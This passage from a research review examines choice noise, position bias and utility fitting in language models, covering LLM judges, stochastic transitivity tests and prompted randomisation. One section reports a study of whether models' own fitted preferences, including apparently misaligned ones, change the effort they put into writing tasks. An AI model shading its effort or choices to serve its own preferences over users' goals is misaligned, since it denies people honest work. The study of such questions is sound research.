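The results on menus with the same portfolio under both labels don't depend on the formula for $V$. Buchanan and Foster score these menus with a *reflexivity index*, which is 1 minus the difference between the two labels' probabilities divided by their sum. An even split scores 1, and a model that always picks the same label scores 0. The favoured label's share is 1 minus half the score. Qwen3 (14B) scores 0.001, so one label gets 99.95% of the probability. Llama 3.1 (8B) has the best score of the twelve, 0.836, which is a 58 to 42 split.

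The table compares these shares with the average position premium on the menus used to estimate κ. A positive premium favours the first option. The last column shows the premium divided by κ, which is the difference in value that the premium can outweigh.

| Model | κ | Favoured label's share, identical options | Average position premium (logits) | Premium in points of return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
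| Gemma 4 (31B) | 1.48 | over 99.99% | −0.57 | −0.4 |
| Qwen3 (14B) | 0.63 | 99.95% | 1.38 | 2.2 |
| Qwen3 (8B) | 0.31 | 99.3% | 0.30 | 1.0 |
| Gemma 2 (9B) | 0.25 | 60% | 0.72 | 2.9 |
| Llama 3.1 (70B) | 0.16 | 87% | 0.59 | 3.6 |
| Ministral 3 (8B) | 0.10 | 96% | 0.38 | 3.9 |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 0.04 | 58% | 0.17 | 4.5 |

Llama 3.1 (8B) looks the most even-handed by the reflexivity index, but being listed first is worth more to a portfolio with this model than with any other, about 4.5 points of return on average. Its position premium is small in logits, but its response to value is even smaller. Because the index is based on probabilities, it favors models that are insensitive to everything.

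The table also shows that the position premium varies between menus. A share of 99.95% corresponds to a logit gap of about 7.6, over five times the average premium for Qwen3 (14B). Qwen3 (8B) favours the first option by about 5 logits when the portfolios are identical and by 0.3 on the efficient menus, but it favours the *second* option by about 1 on randomly drawn menus. Buchanan and Foster acknowledge that their figure for each model is an average over a particular set of menus. Subtracting that average from a near tie may therefore correct it by the wrong amount, possibly in the wrong direction.

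### Separating position from preference

Presenting the same two options in both orders largely avoids this problem, because it measures the position premium on the menu being tested. Suppose a model's A-minus-B logit gap is 3.1 when option $x$ is A and option $y$ is B, and 2.9 when they are swapped. If only content affected the gap, the second gap would be −3.1. The average of the two gaps is the position premium, 3.0, and half their difference is the preference for $x$, 0.1.

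At τ = 1, the model chooses $x$ with probability 95.7% in the first order and 5.2% in the second. The average is 50.5%, which looks like a coin flip, although the choice is nearly deterministic within each order. With greedy decoding, the model would choose $x$ every time in the first order and $y$ every time in the second.

Randomising the order of the options, a common precaution, stops position from favouring either one on average, but the pooled choices still understate the preference. Without a position premium, a model with a preference of 0.1 for $x$ would choose it 52.5% of the time. A premium of 3.0 shrinks the lead over an even split from 2.5 percentage points to 0.45, because in both orders the choice probability is on a flat part of the softmax curve, where a small preference has little effect. An experimenter who pools the two orders and fits a single curve near the tie would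 therefore get a κ about 5.5 times too small. The premium also changes the shape of the curve. When the preference reaches 3.0, the model almost always chooses $x$ in one order but only half the time in the other, so the pooled share is 75%, compared with 95% without the premium.

The premium also increases the number of answers needed to detect a weak preference. Distinguishing a preference of 0.1 from zero at the usual level of confidence takes about 800 answers per order with no premium, but about 4,400 with a premium of 3.0. With that premium and 20 answers per order, the expected number of As is 19.1 in one order and 19.0 in the other.

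### Whether the position effect is harmless

Buchanan and Foster call the position bias harmless because, they say, it appears only when the portfolios are identical. Elsewhere they say that instability becomes observable near indifference, and their data support this second claim. They tested each model on 180 pairs of presentations for each of three kinds of menu, and counted how often it picked the same slot in both orders, which means that position decided the choice.

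| Menu | Average preference, ignoring sign (logits) | Choices decided by position |
|---|---|---|
| One portfolio is better on both return and risk | 6.1 | 0% |
| Higher return comes with higher risk | 4.2 | 14% |
| Fitted utilities are equal | 1.8 | 42% |

Position determines one choice in seven on ordinary trade-offs between portfolios that differ. On menus with equal fitted utility, this share ranges from 27% for Gemma 2 to 59% for Llama 3.1 (70B).

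The value lost in any one of these choices is at most the premium divided by κ, because position can reverse a greedy choice only if the premium exceeds the preference in logits. At the average premiums, this limit is 0.4 points of return for Gemma 4, which an investor might consider minor, and 4.5 points for Llama 3.1 (8B), which is a lot when returns range from 2% to 18%. The fitted utilities describe each model's own preferences, so an investor with a different attitude to risk could lose more, or could gain.

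### Adding an option nobody should want

Buchanan and Foster also added a third portfolio with a lower return and higher risk than either of the first two, and measured how much the odds between the original two changed. Under IIA, they shouldn't change. The index again equals 1 for no change and falls towards 0 as the change grows. It ranged from 0.122 for Gemma 4 to 0.920 for Llama 3.1 (8B). The odds therefore changed by a factor of about 15 for Gemma and about 1.2 for Llama, which could turn an even split into 94 to 6 for Gemma and 54 to 46 for Llama.

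They point out that models with a strong position bias tend to do badly on this index too, and suggest that positional sensitivity makes the odds fragile. Part of the pattern may have a simpler explanation, which is that a model with a large κ converts any disturbance to its valuation into a large change in logits. Among the seven open-weight models, the ranking by κ predicts the ranking on this index almost perfectly, with only Gemma 2 out of place. In units of value, the disturbance is about 1.8 for Gemma and 4 for Llama, which reverses their order. This explanation doesn't fit every closed model, since Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite has a high κ and still scores 0.802.

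### Choice noise at temperature zero

When a language model samples at τ = 1, the noise in its choices comes from both the random draw and everything the utility formula leaves out. In *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?*, Reusens, Goethals and colleagues (2026) removed the random draw by setting the temperature to zero. They asked models to book hotel rooms for a user. Each of 240 questions offered two rooms that differed in view, floor, club access, minibar, smartphone, cancellation terms and price. They then fitted a logit model to the answers. Dividing an attribute's coefficient by the price coefficient gives the willingness to pay for that attribute in Hong Kong dollars.

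A logit model requires noise, but a greedy language model that answers each question once would seem to have none. Reusens and colleagues interpret the noise as unobserved variation across questions. Two questions with the same predicted preference may get different answers because the language model responds to some combination of features that the formula ignores. This interpretation is legitimate, but it changes the meaning of the fitted slope, which is now κ divided by the scale of these deviations and doesn't involve the sampling temperature.

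As the deviations shrink, the fitted slope grows without limit. For example, when the prompt described the user as a student on a tight budget, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the cheaper room every time, so the researchers couldn't fit a logit model. With the basic prompt, which didn't describe the user, the fit was best for Gemini (a pseudo-R² of 0.92, where 1 is perfect) and worst for Llama 3.3 (70B), at 0.63.

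The researchers also ran the questions ten times at a temperature of 0.7 and got broadly similar valuations. This is reassuring about the valuations but provides little evidence about noise, because willingness to pay is a ratio of two coefficients and any change in scale that affects both equally cancels out. Such a change also cancels out in Buchanan and Foster's ρ.

Order affected choices in this experiment too. Based on the price coefficient, listing a room first had the same effect on Llama's choices as cutting its price by about HK$960 a night in one version of the questions and HK$660 in the version with the rooms swapped. The rooms cost HK$1,600 to HK$3,200. For Gemini, the equivalent price cuts were about HK$100 and HK$150, while GPT-4o slightly favoured the second room. Some smaller models were unusable, including Llama 3.2 (3B), which always chose the first room.

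Wording had effects of a similar size. The original description of the hotel club mentioned breakfast and evening cocktails in a panoramic restaurant. When the researchers cut it to a bare statement of access, Llama's valuation fell from HK$1,874 to HK$864, and the other two models' valuations fell by nearly half. A longer description of the harbour view, with sunsets and famous people's boats, nearly doubled Gemini's valuation of the view and more than quadrupled the others'. Extra detail could be taken as evidence of a better room, so this isn't purely noise. Paraphrases that kept the content, which are a cleaner test, changed Gemini's valuations little but made some of Llama's negative.

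### Repeating a question and swapping its options

Much of the other evidence on order effects comes from *LLM judges*, language models that developers use to decide which of two answers is better. Nobody knows the exact value gap between the answers, but the experiments are large and recent, and several compare the effect of resending the same prompt with the effect of swapping the answers.

*Will the Judge Flip?* (Shaik, Villuri and Doboli, 2026) tested four small open-weight judges with greedy choice. *JEV versus LLMs* (2026) tested Jev, a *typed decision model*, which returns a probability for each allowed answer without writing text. *Do MLLM Judges Judge the Edit?* (2026) tested judges of edited images.

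| Judge | Verdicts changed by repeating | Verdicts changed by swapping |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 (4B) | 0% | 19% |
| Qwen3 (8B) | 0% | 30% |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 0% | 43% |
| Qwen3 (1.7B) | 0% | 47% |
| Jev | 1.4% | 8.5% and 8.8% (two tasks) |
| Qwen3.5, on image edits | 10.5% | 60.9% |

The first four judges would appear perfectly reliable in a test that only repeated the prompt. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) therefore report the *excess*, which is the share of verdicts that change when the prompt is altered minus the share that change when the same prompt is repeated.

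Some judges give different verdicts when a comparison is repeated, mostly on a minority of items. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) reports ten runs of each comparison with two commercial judges. All ten verdicts agreed on about 80% of items for Gemini 2.5 Pro and on 92.5% for Claude Haiku 4.5. A judge can be this consistent and still have a large position premium. *BayesJudge* (2026) fits a position term for each of three judges from paired swaps. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the strongest, at −2.35 in favour of the second answer, compared with −0.57 for GPT-4o mini and −0.11 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

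The direction of the effect can also depend on the question. Jev favoured the second statement in one political-science task and showed almost no preference for either position in another, although its developer, TypeSafe, reports that it favours the first option. In *LLMAdBench* (2026), which concerns advertising in chatbot answers, most judges had a residual preference for the second version, but Llama 4 Maverick preferred the first.

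#### Order effects and the size of the gap

If the position premium were the same on every pair, swaps would reverse only choices where the gap between the options was small enough. Several results fit this account. Shaik and colleagues found that Qwen3 (8B) changed its verdict on 37% of pairs from the JudgeBench benchmark but on 17% of pairs from MT-Bench. The other three judges also flipped less often on MT-Bench. A flip rate therefore depends on both the judge and the questions, so comparing rates from different benchmarks can be misleading.

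Lukassen and colleagues offer more direct evidence, because typed decision models output a measure of their confidence. They tested eight such models with swaps and a range of irrelevant cues, such as a claim that most people prefer one answer. In most of the tests, the verdicts that reversed were mainly those with low confidence. But a strong cue can probably reverse clearer verdicts too. When the researchers rewrote the better answer in an emotional tone, the accuracy of a typical model fell from 99% to 42%, and it is unlikely that more than half of those pairs had been close calls.

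*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, states flatly that position bias is most pronounced when the quality gap is small. *Language Models Should be Used to Surface the Unwritten Code of Science* (2025) found a weaker relationship when a model compared scientific papers. The model's verdicts were more consistent when the papers' order was swapped if their review scores were further apart, but the effect was small, though statistically significant. One reason may be that human review scores are a poor measure of how far apart two papers are for the model. Buchanan and Foster compared menus by the model's own fitted utility and found a far steeper relationship, from 42% down to 0%.

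### Models that reason before answering

Buchanan and Foster had four open-weight models explain their reasoning before giving a letter. The position premium grew for all four, though one might expect reasoning first to shrink it.

| Model | Premium without reasoning | Premium with reasoning | κ without reasoning | κ with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 0.17 | 2.63 | 0.04 | 0.18 |
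| Ministral 3 (8B) | 0.38 | 1.52 | 0.10 | 0.24 |
| Gemma 2 (9B) | 0.72 | 2.13 | 0.25 | 0.26 |
| Qwen3 (8B) | 0.30 | −1.14 | 0.31 | 0.61 |

κ rose as well, so the choices became more sensitive to value. But the premium rose faster. Measured in points of return, it went from 4.5 to 14 for Llama and from 1.0 to 1.9 (in the opposite direction) for Qwen. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) similarly reports that judges had fewer extreme position effects on pairs of answers when they skipped the reasoning.

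Results from newer models suggest the opposite. Lukassen and colleagues compared the typed decision models with large language models of 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, which wrote a short explanation before their verdict. Swapping the order of the answers changed the verdicts of all eight typed models but hardly affected the 2026 language models. Perplexity built one of the typed models on Qwen3.8-27B, which was also among the language models tested. The typed model's greater sensitivity to order could therefore come partly from the lack of an explanation, though the extra training that turned it into a decision model could also contribute. Buchanan and Foster's four models all have 9 billion parameters or fewer, so their result may not carry over to larger ones.

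Reasoning also moves the near tie to an earlier token, one that sets the direction of the argument. Once the model has written "so the first portfolio is better", the letter A is almost certain, however close the portfolios were. This may be why the logits of the final verdict predicted flips poorly for Shaik and colleagues, whose judges reasoned briefly first. They scored each predictor by how often it ranked a pair that flips above one that doesn't, where guessing gives 50%. The logit gap at the verdict scored between 52% and 74%. A simple classifier using the network's internal activations just before the verdict scored between 62% and 85%, so the activations contain some information about the instability that the final logits don't. Estimating choice probabilities for a model that reasons requires sampling the whole answer, including the reasoning, many times.

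### A procedure for calibrating choice noise

These experiments suggest how to measure the choice noise of a particular model on a particular kind of decision.

A broad set of menus can show roughly where the model is indifferent, and a second set can then vary the value gap in fine steps around that point. Buchanan and Foster recommend this two-stage design for closed models, because an answer is most informative when the model is equally likely to choose either option. A position premium $b$ moves the point of equal probability away from zero, to a value gap of $b$/κ in one order and −$b$/κ in the other. For Qwen3 (14B), with a premium of 1.38 and a κ of 0.63, these points are 2.2 units from zero. The fine steps should cover both points as well as zero.

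Every menu should appear in both orders. If the first option is always labeled A, swapping the options can't separate a preference for the letter from a preference for the position, so some menus should list B first. Buchanan and Foster tried other, randomly chosen labels and found no meaningful difference. Experiments should also use a few paraphrases, because κ can vary across wordings by many times its standard error.

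If a model's weights are public, one run per menu gives the logits for a single-token choice. Otherwise, the experimenter can repeat the menu and estimate the logit gap between the options from the answers. When the answers split evenly, the standard error of that estimate is about 0.2 with 100 answers and about 0.45 with 20. Each request should start a new conversation so that earlier answers aren't in the context.

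**Fit a curve with separate terms for value, position and lapses.** For a choice between $x$ and $y$, a reasonable form is

$$P(x) = \frac{\ell}{2} + (1-\ell)\,\frac{1}{1+\exp\!\big(-(\kappa\Delta + s\,b)/\tau\big)},$$

where Δ is the value gap in favour of $x$, and $s$ is 1 if $x$ comes first and −1 if it comes second. The *lapse rate* $\ell$ is the share of choices made at random regardless of value. Researchers who study human perception fit curves of this kind, and *A Costly-information Foundation for Psychometric Curves* (2026) gives the general form, with separate lapse terms for the two ends. The lapse rate needs a few menus with very large gaps. *On Agentic Behavioral Modeling* (2026) illustrates why. Noise in the comparison flattens the middle of the curve, whereas noise added after the decision keeps the curve away from 0% and 100% even when the difference is obvious. Without a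 lapse term, the fit would explain occasional blunders on easy menus by lowering κ, which would then be wrong near the tie.

Changing the temperature τ tests whether the variation comes from the sampling draw. If it does, doubling τ should halve the slope and leave κ unchanged. Buchanan and Foster suggest this check for closed models. A slope that falls by less than half suggests noise from another source, such as differences between menus that the value formula omits.

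The last step is to compare predicted and observed choice frequencies on menus not used in the fit, separately for each order of the options. Pooling the orders can hide large errors that cancel. Holding out some of the answers to the same menus isn't enough, because the fit already reflects the peculiarities of those menus.

Buchanan and Foster's two sets of menus give very different position premiums for Qwen3 (8B). The regression on the efficient menus explains 89% of the variation in the corrected logit gap. Its position premium of 0.30 implies that the model will choose the first of two equally valued options about 58% of the time, but the average premium on the random menus implies about 28%.

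## Statistical tests: whether one ranking plus noise explains the choices

Buchanan and Foster could calculate the value gap between two portfolios from their returns and risks, but most options have no such formula. For example, in *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked language models to compare outcomes such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property". Researchers have to estimate the utilities of such options from the choices themselves. They usually assume that each option has one utility and that independent noise explains every departure from the resulting ranking. If that assumption is wrong, a 50% choice rate doesn't necessarily mean that the model values two options equally.

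### Fitting one utility per item

Mazeika and colleagues wrote 500 outcomes as short texts and tested 23 models. Each prompt offered two outcomes and asked the model to answer only "A" or "B". The outcomes form 124,750 possible pairs, so an algorithm picked about 9,000 that were likely to be informative. In the conference version of the paper, each model saw each selected pair 20 times, ten in each order.

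They then give each outcome an average utility and a spread, and choose these numbers to match the observed choice rates as closely as possible. If Δ is the gap between the averages of two outcomes with spreads $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$, the fitted probability of choosing the one with the higher average is

$$p = \Phi(\Delta/s), \qquad s^2 = \sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2.$$

This is Thurstone's rule with a separate spread for each item. The main alternative, the *Bradley-Terry model*, gives each item a single score and applies softmax to the scores of the two items being compared.

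The fitted utilities for OpenAI's GPT-4o predicted 92.0% of held-out pairs, compared with 50.3% for utilities fitted to random answers. Cycles, in which a model prefers $x$ to $y$, $y$ to $z$ and $z$ to $x$, made up less than 1% of sampled triples for the largest models. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that coherent value systems emerge as models grow. The results show that one ranking summarises most of the choices, but not whether independent noise explains the rest.

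### Strong stochastic transitivity

If the noise is independent and has the same distribution for every item, the probability of choosing $i$ over $j$ depends only on the gap between their utilities, and a larger gap gives a higher probability. Suppose $i$ beats $j$ at least half the time and $j$ beats $k$ at least half the time. The gap between $i$ and $k$ is the sum of the two smaller gaps, so

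$$p_{ik} \ge \max(p_{ij},\, p_{jk}).$$

This condition is called *strong stochastic transitivity*, or SST. For example, if a model picks A over B 70% of the time and B over C 60% of the time, it must pick A over C at least 70% of the time. A rate of 65% violates SST, even though the majority choices still give the ranking A, B, C, with no cycle. A model can therefore produce few cycles and still violate SST often.

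SST also implies that if A and B split evenly, they have equal win rates against any third item.

A violation of SST doesn't rule out random utility models in general, because many of them don't have independent, identical noise. Suppose someone chooses a bicycle over a pony half the time, and chooses the same bicycle with a free bell over the plain one almost every time. SST requires them to choose the bicycle with the bell over the pony almost every time too, but they may do so only 51% of the time. Their taste for bicycles varies from day to day, which raises or lowers the value of both bicycles together, so the violation doesn't mean anything is wrong with their preferences.

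A mixture of rankings can even produce cycles. If a third of answers follow the ranking A, B, C, a third follow B, C, A and a third follow C, A, B, then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each two-thirds of the time.

Even the model that Mazeika and colleagues fit can violate SST, because it lets the spread of utilities differ between items. If A, B and C have average utilities of 1, 0.5 and 0, with standard deviations of 0.5, 0.5 and 3, then A beats B 76% of the time and B beats C 57% of the time. A beats C only 63% of the time, less than the 76% that SST requires. The model still rules out cycles, since the item with the higher average always wins more than half the time.

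### A test on seven models and four tasks

In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) tested SST on seven open-weight models. Two of the four tasks have correct answers. They ask which of two US cities has more people and which of two isotopes has the longer half-life. The other two ask which joke is funnier and which person a runaway car should hit, with cases from the Moral Machine experiment. Each task has 50 items, which make 1,225 pairs. Each model answered every pair in both orders and under four wordings of the prompt, several times per version.

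Some violations will appear by chance in any finite sample, so the researchers needed to know how many to expect. They computed each item's average win rate against the other 49. Then they fitted the best non-decreasing curve from the gap between two items' averages to the probability that one beats the other. This curve represents a single ranking plus noise, without assuming a particular shape for the noise. They used it to simulate 1,000 data sets with the same number of answers per pair, and compared the average shortfall from SST in the simulations with the shortfall in the real data.

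The real shortfall was significantly larger than the simulated one for nearly all pairings of model and task. The researchers repeated the test within each of the eight combinations of wording and order. They report results for 27 of the 28 pairings, all significant at the 5% level. The typical excess over the simulations ranged from 0.02 percentage points for Qwen 3.6 (35B) on cities to 9.2 points for OLMo 3 (7B) on the Moral Machine.

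The smallest of these has no practical importance and might not be real. An average win rate can't exceed 100%, so two strong items can have similar averages even if their utilities are far apart. The fitted curve then gives the wrong probability for that pair, and the simulations estimate the sampling error incorrectly. An excess of 9 points is much harder to explain that way.

Chawla and colleagues also say that neither prompt wording nor order can explain the violations, but the evidence on order is weaker than they suggest. In one of their two order settings, the item with the lower number in the data set always comes first, so a premium for the first position favours the lower-numbered item in every comparison. This alone can violate SST. Suppose the premium is 1 logit and, before the premium, item 2 leads item 3 by 0.5 logits and item 3 leads item 1 by 1.5. At τ = 1, item 2 beats item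 3 82% of the time and item 3 beats item 1 62% of the time, but item 2 beats item 1 only 73% of the time.

Pooling the two orders solves this problem if the premium is the same for every pair. If it varies, as Buchanan and Foster found, pairs with a large premium move towards 50% and can still cause violations. Labels could have a similar effect. Chawla and colleagues' published procedure draws two random letters once for each pair, and each item apparently keeps its letter in all of that pair's prompts, so any preference for one letter over another would not average out. This effect may be small, since Buchanan and Foster found that the choice of labels made little difference. A cleaner test would redraw the letters for every prompt and use half the difference in log-odds between the two orders, which removes each pair's premium.

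### Several rankings in one model

Chawla and colleagues' own explanation is that each model's answers come from a mixture of rankings, each of them consistent. Their model has up to five components. Component $k$ produces a share $\pi_k$ of the answers and has its own score $\theta_{ik}$ for every item $i$:

$$p_{ij} = \sum_k \pi_k\left[\frac{\alpha_k}{2} + (1-\alpha_k)\,\frac{1}{1+\exp(-(\theta_{ik}-\theta_{jk}))}\right].$$

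The parameter $\alpha_k$ is the share of the component's comparisons decided by a fair coin flip, whatever the scores. The researchers included it because language models' responses sometimes describe the choice as random. It works like a lapse rate, so it is easiest to detect in the most lopsided pairs. Coin flips alone can't explain the SST violations, because a single component satisfies SST for any value of $\alpha_k$.

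The table gives the effective number of components, which is the exponential of the entropy of the shares. Two equal components count as 2, and a 90/10 split counts as 1.4.

| Model | Moral Machine | Half-lives | Jokes | City populations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (14B) | 4.89 | 4.08 | 1.64* | 2.99 |
| GPT-OSS (20B) | 3.86 | 1.99 | 2.00 | 2.18 |
| Gemma 3 (12B) | 1.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
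| Gemma 4 (31B) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.12 | 1.00 |
| OLMo 3 (7B) | 2.43 | 1.00 | 3.49* | 4.86 |
| Qwen 2.5 (14B) | 2.81* | 4.48 | 1.88 | 3.03 |
| Qwen 3.6 (35B) | 2.85 | 2.97* | 1.00 | 1.11 |

The four asterisks mark fits in which the estimation algorithm converged poorly, so those numbers are unreliable. The three highest counts may also be unreliable because they are close to the maximum of five, and in tests on artificial data the method worked well for up to four components but less well for five.

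In eight of the 28 cases, the method found only one component, but the SST test rejected a single ranking in all eight. For OLMo on half-lives, the excess shortfall was 7.7 points. A mixture with one component can't produce a shortfall, so these violations must have another cause. One possible cause is correlated noise, which Chawla and colleagues acknowledge their method can't distinguish from multiple rankings. Correlated noise is especially plausible for the Moral Machine, where each item combines a type of person with a crossing signal. Some pairs differ only in the signal, just as the two bicycles differ only in the bell.

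Better prediction is stronger evidence for the mixture. The researchers held out a fifth of the pairs at a time, fitted the model to the rest and predicted the win rates of the missing pairs. The mixture matched or beat single-ranking models in most cases. The gains, which the researchers plot but don't tabulate, were largest on half-lives and the Moral Machine. There was little or no gain on jokes and cities, which they attribute to one component having nearly all the weight. This contradicts their table, which lists several components for five of the seven models on jokes and for four on cities. Finding several components therefore doesn't show that the extra rankings improve prediction.

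### Two ways to reach 50%

DeepSeek-R1's answers about Denver show why the number of rankings matters for near ties. Denver is the 19th-largest US city. It ranks about third among the 50 cities in two components, which have a combined share of 41%, and 41st in the main component. If few choices within each component were random, Denver would therefore be chosen about 41% of the time over a city that every component ranks in the middle. The two cities are far apart in every component, but an experimenter who saw only the 41% rate would call them nearly tied.

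Asking the same question again in new conversations doesn't distinguish an indifferent model from one that follows one of two opposed rankings at random each time. Both produce a series of independent coin flips.

Comparisons with other items often help, because tied items should have the same win rates against everything else. If the components agree on the remaining cities, Denver wins about 41% of its comparisons with nearly every city between third and 41st place. The mid-ranked city's win rate falls from nearly 100% against the smallest cities to nearly zero against the largest. One ranking with independent noise can't give two nearly tied cities such different win rates.

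Even this fails when the two rankings are exact opposites and the model uses each equally often. Every pair then splits 50/50, just as it would under complete indifference, and no number of separate comparisons can distinguish the two cases. The experimenter has to collect several choices from one run, for instance by asking for a full ranking of six items. If the model switches between opposed rankings, runs that put A above B will also tend to put C above D, whereas with independent noise the two results are unrelated. A language model may also stay consistent with what it has already written, so a control run should start with A and B in an order the experimenter has chosen at random. If the ranking of C and D follows that order just as closely, the correlation may come from the text.

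Chawla and colleagues describe a language model as a "parliament of thoughts", but add that they mean only that its choices look as if they came from several rankings. This caution matters especially for models that answer without reasoning. With a fixed prompt, such a model draws every answer from the same logits, apart from numerical noise, so it never selects one ranking before it answers. A reasoning model could select one first, since each run may start with a different argument.

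### What held-out accuracy measures

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, fitted the same kind of utility model to seven language models in four domains: religions, animals, countries and political policies. Across the 28 fits, the utilities predicted held-out choices with an average accuracy of 0.944. Zhou and Ackerman take this to mean that a single coherent ranking describes each model's choices well.

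One ranking plus noise explains the choices for most pairs, but most pairs in a set of 150 items are far apart in the ranking. If a fitted ranking were right about 88.8% of pairs and no better than a coin flip on the other 11.2%, its accuracy would be 0.944. Many of the comparisons were also easy. In three domains, each outcome combines a group with the number of its members saved, and the models nearly always ranked saving more members of a group above saving fewer. Average accuracy was highest for religions (0.986), where the numbers went up to 1,000, and lowest for policies (0.921), where there were no numbers.

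If a model's sampled answers to a near tie split 55 to 45, nobody can predict single answers with more than 55% accuracy in the long run, even with perfect knowledge of the probabilities. Mazeika and colleagues predict the majority of 20 answers. For a 55–45 pair, that majority favours the more likely item only 59% of the time. It favours the other item 25% of the time, and the remaining 16% are ties. Zhou and Ackerman set the temperature to zero, so each order of a pair gives one fixed answer. Their data therefore contain no choice rates near 50% except when the two orders give different answers.

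Accuracy also ignores how confident a prediction is. One forecaster may give the favoured item in that pair a 55% chance and another 95%, and both will be right 55% of the time. *Log loss*, the negative logarithm of the probability that a forecaster gave to the actual answer, separates them because it rises sharply for confident mistakes. The first forecaster's average loss is 0.688 and the second's is 1.376. A forecaster who says 50% scores 0.693, hardly worse than the correct forecast. For a single pair, it takes about 800 answers to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a 55% rate from an even split.

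A *reliability curve* avoids this problem by pooling pairs. It groups answers by their predicted probability and plots how often the predicted item won in each group. Forty held-out pairs with predictions near 55% and 20 answers each would supply the 800 answers. But pooling can hide opposite errors. If the predicted item's true win rate is 95% in half of those pairs and 15% in the other half, the average is still 55% and the curve looks perfect. Win counts for individual pairs would reveal the errors, because these pairs would typically give 19 or 3 wins in 20, while a pair with a true rate of 55% nearly always gives between 7 and 15. A test of a utility model near ties should therefore report the reliability curve, the log loss on near-tied pairs, and the spread of those pairs' win rates.

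Chawla and colleagues measure the mean squared error of predicted win rates, which also penalises overconfidence. But they average it over all pairs, so it doesn't show how well the mixture predicts near ties.

### Whether fitted utilities predict other behaviour

A utility model that predicts one kind of choice may predict little of what a system does elsewhere. Zhou and Ackerman tested this with four writing tasks: essays, grant abstracts, technical incident reports and translations from Chinese. The prompt told the model that it was in a competition and that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if its text won. The outcome came from the top third of that model's own fitted ranking in one version and from the bottom third in the other. Three language models that couldn't see the outcome then judged which text was better.

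The text written for the preferred outcome won 51.2% of the decided comparisons, with a 95% interval of 48.7% to 53.6%. None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a significant advantage, and larger utility gaps didn't produce one either. Adding a direct appeal for maximum effort raised the win rate to 76.8% and had a significant effect in 25 of the 28 combinations, so the judges could detect differences in quality. Harmful outcomes, of the kind developers might train a model to avoid supporting, lowered the win rate to 40.5% compared with a prompt that named no outcome.

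So the preferences from the choice task were at most very weak incentives for better writing. Zhou and Ackerman suggest that apparently misaligned preferences of this kind are not necessarily a safety concern. The experiment supports a narrower conclusion, because a model trained to write as well as it can for every user might put in equal effort each time but still act on those preferences when its task is to choose between the outcomes.

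Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, stayed closer to the original choices. They gave four language models medical cases and asked, in separate conversations, for the probability that the patient had a disease and for a decision to diagnose it, rule it out or defer. They then used a logit model to estimate the penalties that each language model's decisions implied for a false positive, a false negative and a deferral. As with κ and τ, only the ratios between these penalties can be estimated from the choices.

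The researchers next used the stated probability and the fitted costs to compute the decision with the lowest expected cost in each case. It matched the actual decision in 61.3% of cases for Llama 4 Scout, 73.1% for DeepSeek-R1, and 74.6% and 82.2% for two settings of GPT-5. With the models' self-reported costs, it matched in only 24.2% to 60.4% of cases. The comparison somewhat favours the fitted costs, because the researchers fitted them to these same decisions. Some models also deferred in almost every case of certain kinds, so always predicting "defer" would have done well in those cases too.

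When Yamin and colleagues supplied the correct probability in the prompt, the models behaved as if deferring had a higher cost. Calculations that updated the probabilities but kept the original fitted costs therefore failed to predict how much the decisions would improve. The correlation between predicted and actual improvement was −0.26, and it rose to 0.75 only after the researchers refitted the costs to the new decisions.

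The matching score has the same weakness near ties as accuracy does. Suppose a missed disease costs four times as much as a false alarm, and deferring costs more than either decision. At a disease probability of 21%, the expected cost is 0.79 for diagnosing the disease and 0.84 for ruling it out. If the noise is large compared with that gap, the logit model predicts that the higher-cost decision will be nearly as common as the lower-cost one. A mismatch there is ordinary choice noise, but a mismatch at a probability of 90% suggests that the fitted costs are wrong. The matching score counts both equally, and only a plot of decisions against the expected-cost gap would separate them.

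## Experiments in which models are asked or trained to randomise

In the choice experiments described so far, researchers did not tell the model how often to pick each option. Other researchers set target probabilities, either by stating them in the prompt or by training the model towards them, so they can compare the model's choices with those targets.

### Asking a model to flip a coin

Because the sampling software makes the random draw, a model prompted to output "1 with probability 70%" needs to produce a particular gap between the logits of the two answers. If the model answers with a single token at τ = 1, the gap has to be ln(7/3), or 0.85. With the same gap, the probability of "1" is 84% at τ = 0.5 and 100% under greedy choice, so a model that produces the requested probability at one temperature won't produce it at others.

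In *Flipping Against All Odds*, Xiao, Zenn and colleagues (2025) asked four language models to answer 0 or 1, with a stated probability of answering 1. They tested every whole-number percentage from 0% to 100%, each in 100 separate conversations, and added up the 101 differences between the stated probability and the observed share of 1s.

The table compares their scores for Llama 3.1 (70B), averaged over four wordings, with two calculated benchmarks. Even a perfect random-number generator wouldn't score zero, because 100 draws seldom match the stated probability exactly.

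| Sampler | Summed error | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect generator, 100 draws each | about 3.1 | 3 points |
| Llama, with rejection sampling | 6.1 | 6 points |
| Llama, asked directly | 19.8 | 20 points |
| Always the more probable value | 25.0 | 25 points |

When Llama was asked directly, it scored closer to a rule that never randomises than to a proper sampler. The other three models (GPT-4.1 nano, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen 2.5) averaged between 20.3 and 21.0.

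The prompt's wording made a large difference. When the prompt stated only the probability of a 1, Llama produced too many 1s and scored 25.4. Stating both probabilities cut the score to 12.5, but the best wording varied between models. Longer reasoning helped Llama slightly and didn't consistently help the others. Llama was also good at recognising when 100 flips generated by ordinary software didn't fit a stated probability, so it apparently understood the request but couldn't carry it out.

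Xiao and colleagues propose a remedy that adapts *rejection sampling*, a standard way of turning draws from one distribution into draws from another. Software flips a fair coin, and the model receives the result and the target probability in its prompt. The model then decides whether to accept the flip or reject it and try again. For a target of 30% ones, it should accept every 0 and 43% of the 1s.

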